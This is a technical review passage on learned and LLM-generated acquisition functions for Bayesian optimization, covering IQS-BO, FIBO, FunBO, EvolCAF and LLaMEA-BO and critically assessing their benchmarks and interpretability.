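The final EI step in OptFormer and ZeroShotOpt restores some transparency, because the formula that makes the final choice is known. The predictions used to calculate EI can also be checked against real results. On Vizier's tuning tasks, OptFormer's predicted probabilities were off by 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 5.3 for a GP. But EI can only choose among the network's proposals. If B is not among ZeroShotOpt's four proposals, it cannot be chosen despite its high EI, and no formula explains why the network left it out.

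## Selection rules trained to predict the best candidate

A program can draw a synthetic function from a prior, evaluate it at every candidate, and label the best one, which the records of existing optimizers don't identify. Geminiani and Klein use these labels to train IQS-BO, a transformer that takes the results so far and a set of candidates and predicts which candidate has the highest value. This makes choosing an experiment a classification problem, so training needs no rewards or records of other optimizers.

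### Training on known answers

The program builds each training example as follows:

1. It draws a function from the prior and evaluates it, with noise, at 4 to 128 inputs. Some of these inputs are evenly spread and others cluster around good results, as in a real run.
2. It draws 64 to 384 candidates. About 70% cover the whole input space, and the rest are random steps away from the three best inputs so far.
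3. It evaluates the function without noise at every candidate and records the best one, J*.
4. The network gives each candidate a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as MetaBO.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, where D is the data and C is the candidate set:

loss = −log p(J* | D, C)

Let π be the correct probabilities, meaning the chance under the prior, given the data, that each candidate is the best in the set. Geminiani and Klein prove that the average loss has two parts:

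average loss = E[H(π)] + E[KL(π ‖ p)]

The entropy H(π) is the uncertainty that remains given the data, and no network can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities p are from π and is zero only when they are equal. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network's output toward the correct probabilities.

Suppose the set contains only A and B, and A is best on 69% of the functions that fit the data. A network that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.79, because its loss is large whenever B is best. The average loss is 0.64 if the network gives A a probability of 0.6, and it reaches its minimum of 0.62, which is the entropy, at 0.69.

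At run time, the program draws a new candidate set, usually of 512 inputs, and evaluates the input with the highest predicted probability of being the best. The network can use the raw data alone or combine it with the predictions of a fixed surrogate, such as a Gaussian process (GP).

### Why the rule picks candidate A

The figure of 69% comes from the predictions for A (mean 1.1, standard deviation 0.1) and B (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.6). If the two are independent, the difference A − B has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.6²) = 0.61. A is therefore best with probability Φ(0.3/0.61) = 0.69, and a perfectly trained network would evaluate A. Expected improvement (EI) picks B because B's rare wins are large, but the size of a win doesn't affect IQS-BO's target.

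With only two candidates and normal predictions, the one with the higher mean is always more likely to be best, however uncertain the other is. With three or more, uncertainty can change which candidate is most likely to be best. Fromer, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum*, give an example with three candidates whose predicted means are 10, 5 and 0. The first two are very uncertain but rise and fall together, while the third is nearly certain. Their probabilities of being best are about 84%, 0% and 16%. The second candidate is almost never the best, because whenever it turns out well, the first turns out better. With two experiments available, their hand-written rule, qPO, therefore tests the first and third candidates, whereas ranking by predicted mean would test the first and second.

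Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, and approximations can change which candidate is picked. *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* (Wang, Zhou and Jegelka, 2015) first estimates the function's maximum, then picks the candidate most likely to reach it. The paper shows that this is the same as upper confidence bound (UCB) with a multiplier that is recalculated at every step. If A and B are the only candidates and the best value so far is 1.0, the estimated maximum is about 1.23 and the multiplier is 0.71, so the rule picks B, while the exact calculation picks A. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probabilities much faster and also relates its estimate to UCB.

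IQS-BO is also an approximation. Its network scores each candidate from the data and that candidate alone, so the ratio between A's probability and B's is the same in every set that contains both, although the correct ratio can depend on the other candidates. Suppose the set also contains two near-duplicates of A. The three share A's 69%, at about 23% each, and B becomes the most likely winner at 31%. A network that gave A and B a ratio of 69 to 31 would keep that ratio here, and the method would still evaluate A. This error looks harmless, and arguably better than the exact answer, which moves away from A's neighborhood only because the set happens to contain three points there.

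Geminiani and Klein measured the approximation error on functions drawn from a GP, where heavy sampling gives nearly exact probabilities. After 10 observations, the network's KL divergence from these probabilities was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a GP with the right kind of kernel, fitted to the same data. After 80 observations, the GP's estimates were slightly closer than the network's.

### Exploration without an exploration term

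The version of IQS-BO without a surrogate explores even though the loss doesn't reward exploration and it receives no estimate of uncertainty. When there is little data, the functions that fit the data peak in many different places, so the candidate most likely to be the best can be far from any observation. Each new result rules out some of those functions, and the probability concentrates around the best inputs found.

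To measure this, Geminiani and Klein fitted a separate GP to the data in 2,400 situations from optimization runs and found the weight w for which picking the candidate with the highest μ + wσ best reproduced the network's choices. The weight fell from 0.56 after 10 observations to 0.04 after 100. When they fitted the same formula to the candidates that really were best, the weight fell in a similar way, while EI's weight declined only slowly. A single weight is a crude summary of a network's behaviour, but the trend is clear.

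The formula switches from A to B at a weight of 0.6. Even after 10 observations, a rule using the network's average weight would choose A, which scores 1.156 to B's 1.136.

Fromer and colleagues call the same criterion pure exploitation, which seems to contradict these findings. The criterion does select uncertain inputs, but only because one of them might be the best candidate. It doesn't account for how a result could improve later choices.

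### What the ablations show

Geminiani and Klein also trained or ran IQS-BO with one part changed at a time. They compared each variant with the original in 900 pairs of runs on ten three-variable problems, and both runs in a pair started from the same data. The table gives the range over runs that started from 10, 20 or 40 observations.

| Change to IQS-BO | Runs in which the original ended with lower regret |
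|---|---|
| Train it to predict each candidate's improvement | 84–87% |
| Spread all candidates over the space, with none placed near the best inputs | 84–88% |
| Give partial credit to other good candidates | 58–61% |
| Use 128 candidates | 57–58% |
| Use 2,048 candidates | 46–50% |
| Choose two inputs from one set of scores, not one after the other | 56–59% |

The variant trained to predict improvement approximates EI, and it explored for too long. This is evidence against EI as a training target for this network, but it doesn't show why EI did worse. Most candidates bring no improvement, so the target may have been harder for the network to learn. Geminiani and Klein also report that a GP-based version of IQS-BO beat the ordinary EI formula applied to the same GP, though this comparison depends on the training prior.

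The candidate-set result suggests that much of the method's success depends on its hand-written sampler. In a cube with three input variables, 512 evenly spread points are about an eighth of the cube's width apart, so a network that can choose only among them has little chance of refining a good input. EI, UCB and the other hand-written rules also did badly with such sets. IQS-BO needs the sampler to place some candidates close to the best inputs found so far, and a person decided how many and how close. The exact recipe matters less, since the GP version did about as well with ten others, without retraining, as long as they included small steps away from the best inputs.

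The gain in the last row of the table is harder to explain. In theory, ruling out the first pick rescales the other probabilities without changing their order, so the two highest-scoring candidates should already be the best pair. IQS-BO instead takes its first pick as an additional input when it makes the second, and draws a new candidate set. The gain probably comes from correcting the network's approximation errors and from having more candidates to choose from.

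### Thompson sampling and FIBO

A program can choose each candidate with a probability equal to its chance of being best, rather than always evaluating the most likely winner. This rule is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. With A and B, it would test A 69% of the time and B 31%. As *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* explains, the software doesn't have to compute these percentages, because it can draw one complete function from the GP conditioned on the data and evaluate the black-box function where the drawn function peaks.

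Drawing and maximizing a function takes time at every step. Bijl, Schön and colleagues (2016), in *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to Thompson sampling for Bayesian optimization*, avoided the search by keeping a sample-based approximation of where the maximum might lie. Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, train a network to produce such samples directly. Their method, FIBO, has a transformer that condenses the data into a vector and a second network, called a normalizing flow, that turns random noise into possible locations of the maximum. The training loss is:

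loss = −log p(x* | D)

Here x* is the true location of a synthetic function's maximum. By the same argument as for IQS-BO, the loss is lowest when the network's distribution over locations matches the correct one under the prior. A sample from the trained network is then a Thompson sample.

FIBO's labels take more computation to produce than IQS-BO's. Finding the best of a few hundred candidates takes a few hundred function evaluations, while finding x* requires a search over the whole space that could stop at a lower peak. Sutter and colleagues run the search from several starting points to reduce this risk. They can then reuse each maximum with many data sets from the same function, because its location doesn't depend on which points the data set contains.

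FIBO suits laboratories that run many experiments at once, since it can propose a batch of 50 inputs by drawing 50 independent samples. Sutter and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the starting value to the optimum each method covered in 200 evaluations. On functions from FIBO's training prior, with batches of 10, FIBO covered 93% and a GP with EI covered 99%. FIBO took 0.12 seconds to make its proposals and the GP took 9 seconds. With batches of 50, FIBO covered 92% and the GP 93%. On chemistry problems, FIBO covered 82–87% and the GP 87–89%.

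The paper describes these results as matching standard methods, and its tests on the chemistry problems found no statistically significant difference, though this is weak evidence that none exists. In the 99% case, FIBO had about seven times as much of the distance left to cover as the GP did. The GP had an advantage there because the test functions came from a GP and the software refitted its model at every step.

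### Known answers in other decision problems

Both Sutter and colleagues and Geminiani and Klein apply an idea that Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) had tested on simpler decision problems in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. One problem was to choose repeatedly among five options with unknown average rewards. Lee and colleagues generated many such problems, gave a transformer the results of random choices, and trained it to predict the option with the highest average. Although they never trained it to explore, its total regret over 500 steps was about as low as with UCB or Thompson sampling when it drew its choices from the predicted probabilities.

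Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to posterior sampling, a general form of Thompson sampling, if the network has learned the training distribution exactly. The network can also pick up regularities that nobody described to it. In one test, a hidden linear formula linked the rewards of different options. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this link, but the network used the link and clearly outperformed that version. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) develops a more general theory that allows training labels from any expert algorithm and includes this method as a special case.

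The theory requires that whoever collected the training data had no private knowledge of the answer. Lee and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by mixing in extra examples of the best option, and the resulting network behaved more like a cautious rule that avoids options with little data. IQS-BO similarly depends on its sampler drawing candidates using only the data. If the sampler added the function's true maximum to every set, the network could learn to identify the added point, which would not help on a real problem.

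### What training fixes in advance

The correct probability that A is best depends on which functions the trainer includes in the prior. Suppose the prior also includes functions with narrow peaks, and 40% of the functions that fit the data have such a peak at B, high enough to beat A. With the same data, B's probability rises from 0.31 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.59, and the rule picks B.

Geminiani and Klein trained IQS-BO on two priors. The first consists of GP draws, and its range of smoothness covers only two of their ten three-variable test problems. The second mixes GP draws with warped functions, narrow bumps and plateaus, and its range covers nine of the ten. IQS-BO did better with the mixture, but it also did fairly well on functions that neither prior resembled. The theorem does not explain this result, because it applies only to functions drawn from the prior.

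Each network also works for only one number of input variables and is trained for a particular batch size. A network trained to choose two inputs at a time covered 44% of the distance to the optimum when choosing 50 at a time, while one trained on batches of 50 covered over 90%. Training takes roughly three to six hours on one graphics card for problems with three or four variables, so retraining is inconvenient but feasible.

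The rule is also myopic. On the Rhino-2 functions, the informative query at 0.2 is never the maximum, so a network that had learned FIBO's target exactly would never query there. IQS-BO wouldn't either, if the candidate set were fine enough to include the peak. Geminiani and Klein list an objective that accounts for the remaining budget as future work.

### Whether a prediction that is acted on is still a prediction

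IQS-BO outputs the probability that a candidate is the best, which, unlike MetaBO's scores, can be checked by counting how often the prediction is right. If it gives candidate A a probability of 0.69, then over many synthetic cases with that output, the top candidate should turn out to be the best about 69% of the time.

At run time, though, the program evaluates the top candidate and adds the result to the data for its next prediction. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines systems whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A system that predicts car crashes, for example, may help drivers avoid them and so make its own predictions wrong. Reinforcement learning usually encourages a system to cause changes that raise its reward. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't, because the training examples don't depend on the system's earlier predictions.

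IQS-BO's training for single queries fits the supervised case, since the program fixes the function and the best candidate before the network picks one. Batch training fits less clearly. If the first pick is already the best candidate, the program skips the loss for later picks, so the network's pick affects what it is trained on next. The program passes no gradient back through the pick, so training doesn't adjust the weights to exploit this effect. If a laboratory retrained the network on records of the laboratory's past runs, the training data would be less independent of the network, because the network's earlier picks would have shaped them.

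A single line of code outside the network turns its prediction into a choice, and changing that line changes the behaviour. Lee and colleagues use the same trained network with two different rules. When the data set is fixed, the program takes the most likely option, and when it can keep collecting data, it draws an option at random according to the predicted probabilities. A chemist could also read the probabilities and ignore them, but with the automatic step included, IQS-BO is a selection policy because it maps the data so far to the next input.

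Geminiani and Klein also had to choose what the network would predict. Their ablation shows that it would have searched differently if they had trained it to predict the candidate with the largest expected gain. Even when the network correctly predicts which candidate is most likely to be the best, whether to test that candidate next depends on the experimenter's goal.

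## Acquisition functions written as code by language models

A language model can write a selection rule as a short, readable program, whereas the trained networks in the previous sections store their rules in weights. FunBO, the method of Aglietti and colleagues, finds such programs by having a language model repeatedly rewrite existing ones and keeping the versions that perform well. It adapts FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers had used to find new solutions to mathematical problems. Most of FunBO's programs take a minute to read, but it is often unclear why they work.

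### How FunBO searches

FunBO starts from a Python function that computes expected improvement (EI). Its inputs are the Gaussian process (GP) mean and variance at each candidate, the best value so far, and a constant β that defaults to 1. Its output is the position on the candidate list of the next input to evaluate. Every later function has the same inputs and output, and the search repeats these steps:

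1. The software puts two stored functions in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening of a new function described as an improved version.
2. Codey, a Google language model trained on code, writes 12 versions of the new function.
3. The software discards versions that do not run or do not return a number.
4. For each remaining version, it runs a full optimization, usually of 30 evaluations, on every training function.
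5. It stores the version with its average score.

Written for maximization, the score on one training function is:

score = (1 − final regret / initial regret) + (1 − T_h / T)

T is the budget, and T_h is the number of evaluations before the run reached the maximum, or T if it never did. Suppose a run starts from a value of 0, the maximum is 2.0 and the budget is 30 evaluations. A rule that finds the maximum after 12 evaluations scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. A rule that reaches 1.99 after three evaluations and then stops improving scores 0.995, because speed counts only if the run reaches the exact maximum of the candidate list. Many laboratories would prefer the second rule. Aglietti and colleagues acknowledge that a score reflecting the whole course of a run might work better.

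The software keeps the functions in ten groups, called islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and the new one goes back there, so the islands develop independently. Within an island, the software favors functions with high scores, then those with short code. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a function from a surviving island. After 48 hours, it takes the top fifth of all functions and returns the one that does best on separate validation functions.

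### A function with an explanation

In the first experiment, Aglietti and colleagues looked for a rule that would work on many kinds of problem. They trained on three test functions with one variable and validated on a fourth. In the notation used for EI, where b is the best value so far and z = (μ − b)/σ, the search returned:

score(x) = (μ(x) + βσ(x) − b) Φ(z + β) + σ(x) φ(z + β)

This is the EI formula with the predicted mean μ replaced by the upper confidence bound (UCB) μ + βσ. The first term is large when the raised mean exceeds the best value so far, and the second rewards uncertainty, as in EI. Setting β to 0 gives EI. This rule and EI can rank two candidates differently only if the candidates' standard deviations differ.

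The discovered rule scores candidates A and B from the earlier example at 0.20 and 0.49, so it picks B, as EI does. The two rules disagree when A is compared with a candidate D that has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. EI scores A higher, by 0.108 to 0.050, but the discovered rule scores D higher, by 0.24 to 0.20. Aglietti and colleagues describe the rule as a more exploratory combination of EI and UCB. On a function with many local peaks, EI and UCB got stuck after a few evaluations, while the discovered rule kept exploring and found the optimum.

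Their account explains what the rule does but not why the shift should be one standard deviation. The starting program sets β to 1 by default. The shift also changes the score from the average gain under the GP's predictions to the gain one would expect if every predicted mean were one standard deviation too low. Nobody has argued that the predicted means are too low by that amount.

### Functions without one

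In their summary for the 2025 ICML conference, Aglietti and colleagues describe the discovered functions as transparent and easy to understand. Their paper includes the code for the functions it reports but explains only the one above. The others mix familiar quantities with steps that have no obvious purpose.

| Task used in the search | Familiar part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from a GP | EI, squared | Division by (1 + z²σ)² |
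| Goldstein-Price test function | Variance times the chance of a gain of at least half a standard deviation | A line that rescales the variance of one candidate near the middle of the list |
| Hartmann test function | Terms that resemble EI | Powers of Φ(z), and a cap on the score |
| Tuning AdaBoost, a classifier | Terms in z and σ | Usually skips its own top choice and takes the next one |
| Ackley test function | Terms in z and σ | Sets the scores of the first half of the list to zero |

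The function for Hartmann shows how far reading can go. It first computes:

v = (μ − b) Φ(z)³ + (1 + Φ(z) + Φ(z)²) φ(z)

The function cubes EI's factor Φ(z). Cubing shrinks the first term when an improvement is uncertain, but there is no derivation for it. In the second term, the function replaces σ, the factor that makes EI zero at inputs already evaluated, with a number between 1 and 3. The best input so far, where z is about 0, therefore gets a v of 0.70, higher than A's 0.68 or B's 0.56.

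The last line of the code passes v through a curve that reaches 1 at v = 0.1 and stays there. A, B and the best input so far all score exactly 1, and Python breaks the tie by taking the first one listed. Read literally, the rule picks the first listed candidate whose predicted mean is no more than about 1.7 standard deviations below the best value, even if the run has already evaluated it. A run could then repeat the same noise-free evaluation until the budget ran out.

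This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the function performed about as well as the standard rules or better. The code that ran may have differed from the printed code. The optimization loop in the same appendix passes the function the candidates' locations instead of their predicted means, so at least that listing was probably simplified for print. A real advantage of code is that readers can find problems like this, which they could not have done by inspecting MetaBO's weights.

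The rule for GP draws has a subtler problem, which is that its choice can depend on the units of measurement. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, so the rule ranks candidates by EI/(1 + z²σ). The denominator adds a fixed 1 to a term that changes with the units. Suppose candidate E has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The rule scores A at 0.098 and E at 0.050. If these numbers are in centimeters and the experimenter converts them to meters, the scores become 0.00108 and 0.00123, and the rule picks E. EI prefers E in both units. The training functions all came from GPs with a prior standard deviation of 1, so the search never penalized this dependence.

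Several functions also depend on a candidate's position in the list. FunBO's functions receive no coordinates, but the list is fixed for each problem, so a candidate's position identifies its location. A rule that ignores the first half of the list may only reduce the number of points to choose from, or it may exploit where optima tended to lie in training. Shuffling the list and rerunning the rule would help distinguish these two explanations.

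The rule that raises the mean by one standard deviation almost has a readable criterion, in the sense used earlier for hand-written rules. The Hartmann function does not come close, although its code is only a few lines long.

### A rule that rewards expensive experiments

*Evolve Cost-aware Acquisition Functions Using Large Language Models* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar search, called EvolCAF, to problems in which some experiments cost more than others. GPT-3.5-turbo combined and modified a population of 10 acquisition functions over 20 generations. These could use all past data, the predicted cost c(x) of each input, and the remaining budget R. The search tested each acquisition function on two test functions with ten different starting data sets, and discarded any that took more than 60 seconds.

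The winning function is the sum of a modified EI, a cost term −R exp(−c(x)), and a term that rewards distance from past inputs. The cost term is higher for expensive inputs, especially early in a run, when R is large. Yao and colleagues see this as a remedy for older rules that divide EI by cost and so tend to avoid expensive regions where the optimum may lie.

However, their test problems may explain much of the benefit. They defined the cost as exp(−distance to the optimum), which is highest at the optimum, both in the search and on the 12 synthetic functions they used for testing. A rule that favors expensive inputs therefore moves toward the optimum. On the two-variable Ackley function with a budget of 300, the rule made 306 evaluations at an average cost of about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, so nearly all of them were very close to the optimum. It ended 0.05 from the best possible value,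 compared with 1.23 for EI. Without the cost term, the gap was 1.27.

Yao and colleagues also tuned image classifiers, with running time as the cost. When time was limited, their rule beat the hand-written ones on two of three data sets, and the older rule that divides EI by cost won on the third. These results are better evidence, although larger networks and longer training often raise both cost and accuracy, so the same shortcut may have helped. They list other cost functions as future work.

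The language model also wrote a description of the function, but it doesn't match the code. According to the description, the function maximizes information gain. The code multiplies the modified EI by one minus a measure of information gain, so a more informative experiment gets a smaller multiplier. The modified EI term can also discourage exploration. For a candidate whose predicted mean equals the best value, the term is 0.40s if the prediction is certain and 0.17s if its standard deviation is 2s, where s is the standard deviation of the results so far.

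The printed code also switches off gradient tracking while it computes the modified EI. As a result, only the cost and distance terms guide the gradient search inside each step, and the modified EI matters only when the software compares scores. The paper's formula doesn't show this, so a scientist who relied on the formula or the description would misjudge how the rule behaves.

### Evolving the whole algorithm

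*LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write complete Bayesian optimization algorithms, including the starting design, the surrogate and the acquisition function. The prompt contains a working template of the whole loop because early attempts without one failed. The model then improves one existing algorithm or combines two. Each search generates up to 100 algorithms, and an algorithm that crashes scores zero.

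The score measures how quickly an algorithm approaches the optimum on 10 of the 24 functions in the standard BBOB benchmark, each with five variables and 100 evaluations. The researchers left out some functions whose optima tend to lie near the center, since an algorithm could do well on them just by searching there. If two programs have the same score, the shorter one ranks higher.

The generated algorithms beat established optimizers on 19 of the 24 functions with five variables. The search had used ten of the 24, so at least nine of the wins were on the other 14. Li and colleagues also report good results with more variables and on machine learning tasks outside BBOB, which makes pure memorization of the search functions unlikely.

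These programs are typically under 250 lines, but they are harder to understand than a single formula because their parts interact. Hvarfner and colleagues showed that changing the GP's length-scales can turn EI into a local search. In an evolved algorithm, the surrogate and the acquisition function change together, so someone who reads only the acquisition function could misunderstand how the algorithm explores.

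*LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) extends the approach to problems with several objectives. It also describes a related system, LLaMEA-HPO, in which a conventional tuning program sets the adjustable numbers in each generated algorithm. A reader would then know that these numbers came from tuning, but not why they work.

### Choosing a standard rule at every step

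A language model can also choose among existing acquisition functions instead of writing new ones. In *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash picks one of 12 standard functions before each evaluation. It receives a short text with the remaining budget, the number of variables, the best value so far, the range of results, the distance from the last input to its nearest neighbor, and the GP's fitted length-scales and output scale. It replies with the name of a function and a justification. Ordinary software then maximizes that function, or UCB if the reply is invalid.

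On 50 problems, the method's area under the regret curve was on average 9.7% lower than that of the best fixed rule. Choosing among the 12 at random did worse than always using EI, so variety alone doesn't account for the gain. The model tended to explore when progress had stalled and to exploit when little budget remained. Performance fell when the researchers removed any part of the text.

Each of the 12 rules has a definition that an expert can look up, but the choice among them has none. That choice can decide the experiment. With candidates A and B, probability of improvement picks A and EI picks B, so a model that names one of these rules has in effect picked the candidate. (Some choices matter less, such as the one between EI and its logarithm, which are both on the list.)

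Ngo and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds because the model reasons over all this information. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the model's choices depend on the information. A model could respond to the remaining budget without reasoning in the way its justification describes. The same model writes the justification, and the method doesn't check whether it describes what determined the choice. An auditor could change the budget in the text and see whether the choice changes as the justification implies. The result would apply to that version of the model, and a later version could choose differently given the same data.

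### Whether discovered rules overfit

Even in 2026, little published work seems to test systematically whether discovered acquisition functions could be simplified or are overfitted to the problems used to find them. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, rate algorithms written by language models as medium for both auditability and explainability, because the code is readable but has no formal guarantees. They also describe a reproducibility crisis in this field. For example, FunSearch's best-known mathematical result appeared in only 4 of 140 runs. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of results and publishing the scoring program.

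FunBO has the same weakness. Aglietti and colleagues reproduced their results for specific families of functions in separate runs, but needed several runs to find a rule that worked across families. If they chose among those runs using the test functions, the reported performance would be too optimistic. They also maximized every rule over a fixed list of candidates, which makes the comparison fair. But the gradient search in most software would have no slope to follow on the flat top of a rule like the one for Hartmann.

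Some checks are easy when an acquisition function is written as code. A researcher can delete a line and rerun the benchmark, as Yao and colleagues did with whole terms, or rerun it with the results in different units. They could also test a claim that a rule explores more than EI. *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how exploratory an acquisition function's choices are, which would apply as easily to a discovered rule as to a standard one.

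## Whether learned rules find better results

Learned selection rules outperform hand-written ones most clearly on new tasks similar to those they were trained on. On other tasks the advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears, and part of it comes from better predictions or better candidates rather than better selection. Nearly all of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods, so it matters which hand-written rule they compared against, how they set it up, and what information each method had in advance.

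### Tasks like the training tasks

Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO on three standard functions with two or three variables. They made many variants of each function by shifting it by up to a tenth of the width of the search space and rescaling it by up to 10%, then trained on some and tested on others. Each run had 30 evaluations, and the results are medians over 100 runs. MetaBO had much lower regret than expected improvement (EI), especially early in a run. EI did better than probability of improvement (PI) and upper confidence bound (UCB) in every experiment.

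Unlike EI, however, MetaBO had learned about the family of functions. A fairer comparison is with the transfer acquisition framework (TAF), a hand-written method that also uses earlier tasks. It fits a Gaussian process (GP) to each earlier task and combines the improvements that those GPs predict with EI on the new task. When both methods learned from the same 50 functions, TAF started with lower regret, but MetaBO overtook it after a few evaluations. They still did not have equal data, because TAF stored 100 results per function, while MetaBO's training could evaluate the functions as often as needed.

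A test on tuning machine learning models compared the methods more evenly. It used existing results for two types of classifier, support vector machines with 144 settings and AdaBoost with 108, on 50 data sets. MetaBO and TAF learned from the same results on 35 of the data sets, and MetaBO had lower regret than TAF and EI on the other 15. Aglietti and colleagues later used the same data to compare FunBO, MetaBO and the standard rules, with 20 evaluations per run. FunBO's rule did best on AdaBoost. On support vector machines it did about as well as MetaBO and the standard rules, which suggests MetaBO's lead there is smaller than the original test indicated.

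The test on a physical machine is stronger evidence. A Furuta pendulum is a rod hinged to an arm that a motor rotates, and the task was to find four controller settings that keep the rod balanced upright for five seconds. MetaBO trained only in a simplified simulation without friction, with masses and lengths between 75% and 125% of the real ones. In ten runs on the real pendulum, it consistently found a working controller in fewer than ten trials, while EI and TAF did not reliably find one within 25. EI had no simulation data, but TAF had 20,000 simulated results, so knowledge of the simulator alone doesn't explain MetaBO's success. The main limitation is that the test used only one pendulum, with dimensions in the middle of the training range.

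If tasks share no structure, a learned rule can't gain from knowing the family, but it should at least match EI. Volpp and colleagues found that MetaBO did so on functions drawn from a GP. In a similar test by Aglietti and colleagues with three variables, FunBO's rule matched EI and MetaBO did worse than both. That test restricted every rule to a fixed grid of 1,728 points and switched off MetaBO's finer searches, which may explain the different result.

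Both groups also set the GP's length-scales in advance by fitting the GP to the functions, including the test functions. This helps EI as well as the learned rules, so it doesn't clearly favor either. But a real user has to estimate the length-scales from a handful of results, and MetaBO's network would then receive predictions unlike those it trained on. Volpp and colleagues say MetaBO works with refitting the GP during a run, but they didn't refit it in their experiments.

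### Unfamiliar tasks

Volpp and colleagues intend MetaBO for tasks from its training family, but they also tested it outside that range. They varied a simulated pendulum's masses and lengths and counted the evaluations MetaBO needed to reach a regret that, in their experience, was low enough to allow stabilization on the real system. MetaBO coped better with heavier, longer pendulums than with lighter, shorter ones. When the masses and lengths were 50% to 70% of the real values, or smaller, it did not reach the threshold in 30 evaluations. Light, short pendulums move faster and are harder to balance, so the task had also become harder. They report these tests only for MetaBO, and without EI's results on the same pendulums we can't tell how much of the failure came from the training.

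In FunBO's broadest test, the training data was much less related to the test functions. Aglietti and colleagues tested the rule that adds one standard deviation to the predicted mean, which they had found using one-variable functions, on nine other functions with one to six variables. On average, it reached the optimum faster and more accurately than EI, UCB and PI.

Three features of the study's design limit what can be concluded from this comparison. UCB's multiplier was fixed at 1, below the usual defaults of about 2. FunBO's rule apparently won by exploring more, so a higher multiplier might have closed some of the gap. Each run also began with a single result, the worst on the grid, whereas most users would start with several inputs spread over the space. Finally, the grid for the six-variable function had only 729 points, equivalent to three values per variable. The study counts the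 best of those points as the optimum, so it doesn't test whether a rule can refine a good input.

Aglietti and colleagues also compared FunBO with FSAF, which adapts to a new task from a few examples. After both methods adapted to five shifted versions of the Ackley function, FunBO's rule did better than FSAF and the standard rules on 100 other versions. According to the paper's appendix, the test versions were shifted by up to 0.3 and the five examples by only up to 0.1, so most of the test was out of distribution for both methods. The FunBO rule in this test ignores the first half of the candidate list, so its lead may depend on the order of the list.

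Geminiani and Klein compared IQS-BO with a stronger baseline, a GP that refits its length-scales in every round and chooses inputs with a version of LogEI. They used the 24 BBOB functions, which range from discontinuous to very smooth, and twelve others chosen to be unlike either of IQS-BO's training priors. IQS-BO trained on the varied prior, which includes bumps and plateaus, had lower average regret than the GP method in 60% to 74% of paired runs. The version trained only on GP draws did about as well as the GP method. On new functions from that GP prior, the GP method did better than all the learned ones because its assumptions were close to correct.

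ZeroShotOpt, the transformer that Meindl and colleagues trained on runs of 12 versions of Bayesian optimization, had a narrower lead. They tested it against those same 12 versions on GP draws like its training functions, on standard test functions, and on model-tuning tasks from HPO-B. Each run had 50 evaluations, ten of them random. The table gives average scores, which measure progress from the typical starting value toward the optimum, so higher is better. All the GPs in the table use a Matérn kernel.

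| Method | GP draws | Standard test functions | Model-tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShotOpt | 0.647 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| GP with LogEI | 0.629 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| GP with EI | 0.604 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| GP with joint entropy search | 0.518 | 0.804 | 0.915 |
| ZeroShotOpt, fine-tuned on related tasks | | | 0.913 |

ZeroShotOpt ranked first on the first two groups, but its lead of 0.003 on the standard test functions is no larger than the variation between repeated sets of runs. It came eighth on the tuning tasks. Additional training on runs from the same families of tuning tasks raised it to second place, just behind joint entropy search, which used no such data.

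How well a learned method compares also depends on the baseline. On the tuning tasks, ZeroShotOpt beat EI but lost to LogEI, which computes the same criterion more accurately. On the GP draws, it led EI by 0.043 and LogEI by 0.018, so more than half of its gain disappears against the better implementation. MetaBO's tests predate LogEI, and FunBO's used plain EI on a fixed grid. The grid avoids the failed gradient searches that cause much of EI's trouble, but users of modern software would not be choosing between FunBO's rule and EI on a grid.

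Meindl and colleagues argue that ZeroShotOpt does fairly well everywhere without the user having to choose any settings. That is useful because a user can't know in advance that joint entropy search will come first on tuning tasks and tenth on GP draws. However, LogEI with the Matérn kernel also does fairly well everywhere, coming second, joint second and fifth.

### The same model and the same candidates

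Geminiani and Klein compared selection rules by changing only the rule, because a comparison between two complete systems can't show whether the rule made the difference. Every method used the same GP, candidate sets and procedure for choosing two inputs per round. The rule was either their trained network, which received the GP's predictions, or one of six hand-written rules: EI, PI, UCB, Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient and max-value entropy search. They used ten problems with three variables, including seven standard test functions and simulations of two real experiments, and repeated each problem 90 times. Runs began with 10, 20 or 40 results and added 60 evaluations.

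The network ended with lower regret than each of the six rules in 61% to 79% of paired runs, except that it tied with UCB in runs that began with 10 or 20 results. The researchers had chosen UCB's multiplier after seeing the outcomes, which a real user couldn't do. They also measured average regret over the whole run, which rewards early progress. On that measure, the network beat all six rules with 20 or 40 starting results and was close to EI and UCB with 10. The error bars are about three percentage points, but they apply only to these ten problems, and the uncertainty about a new problem is much larger.

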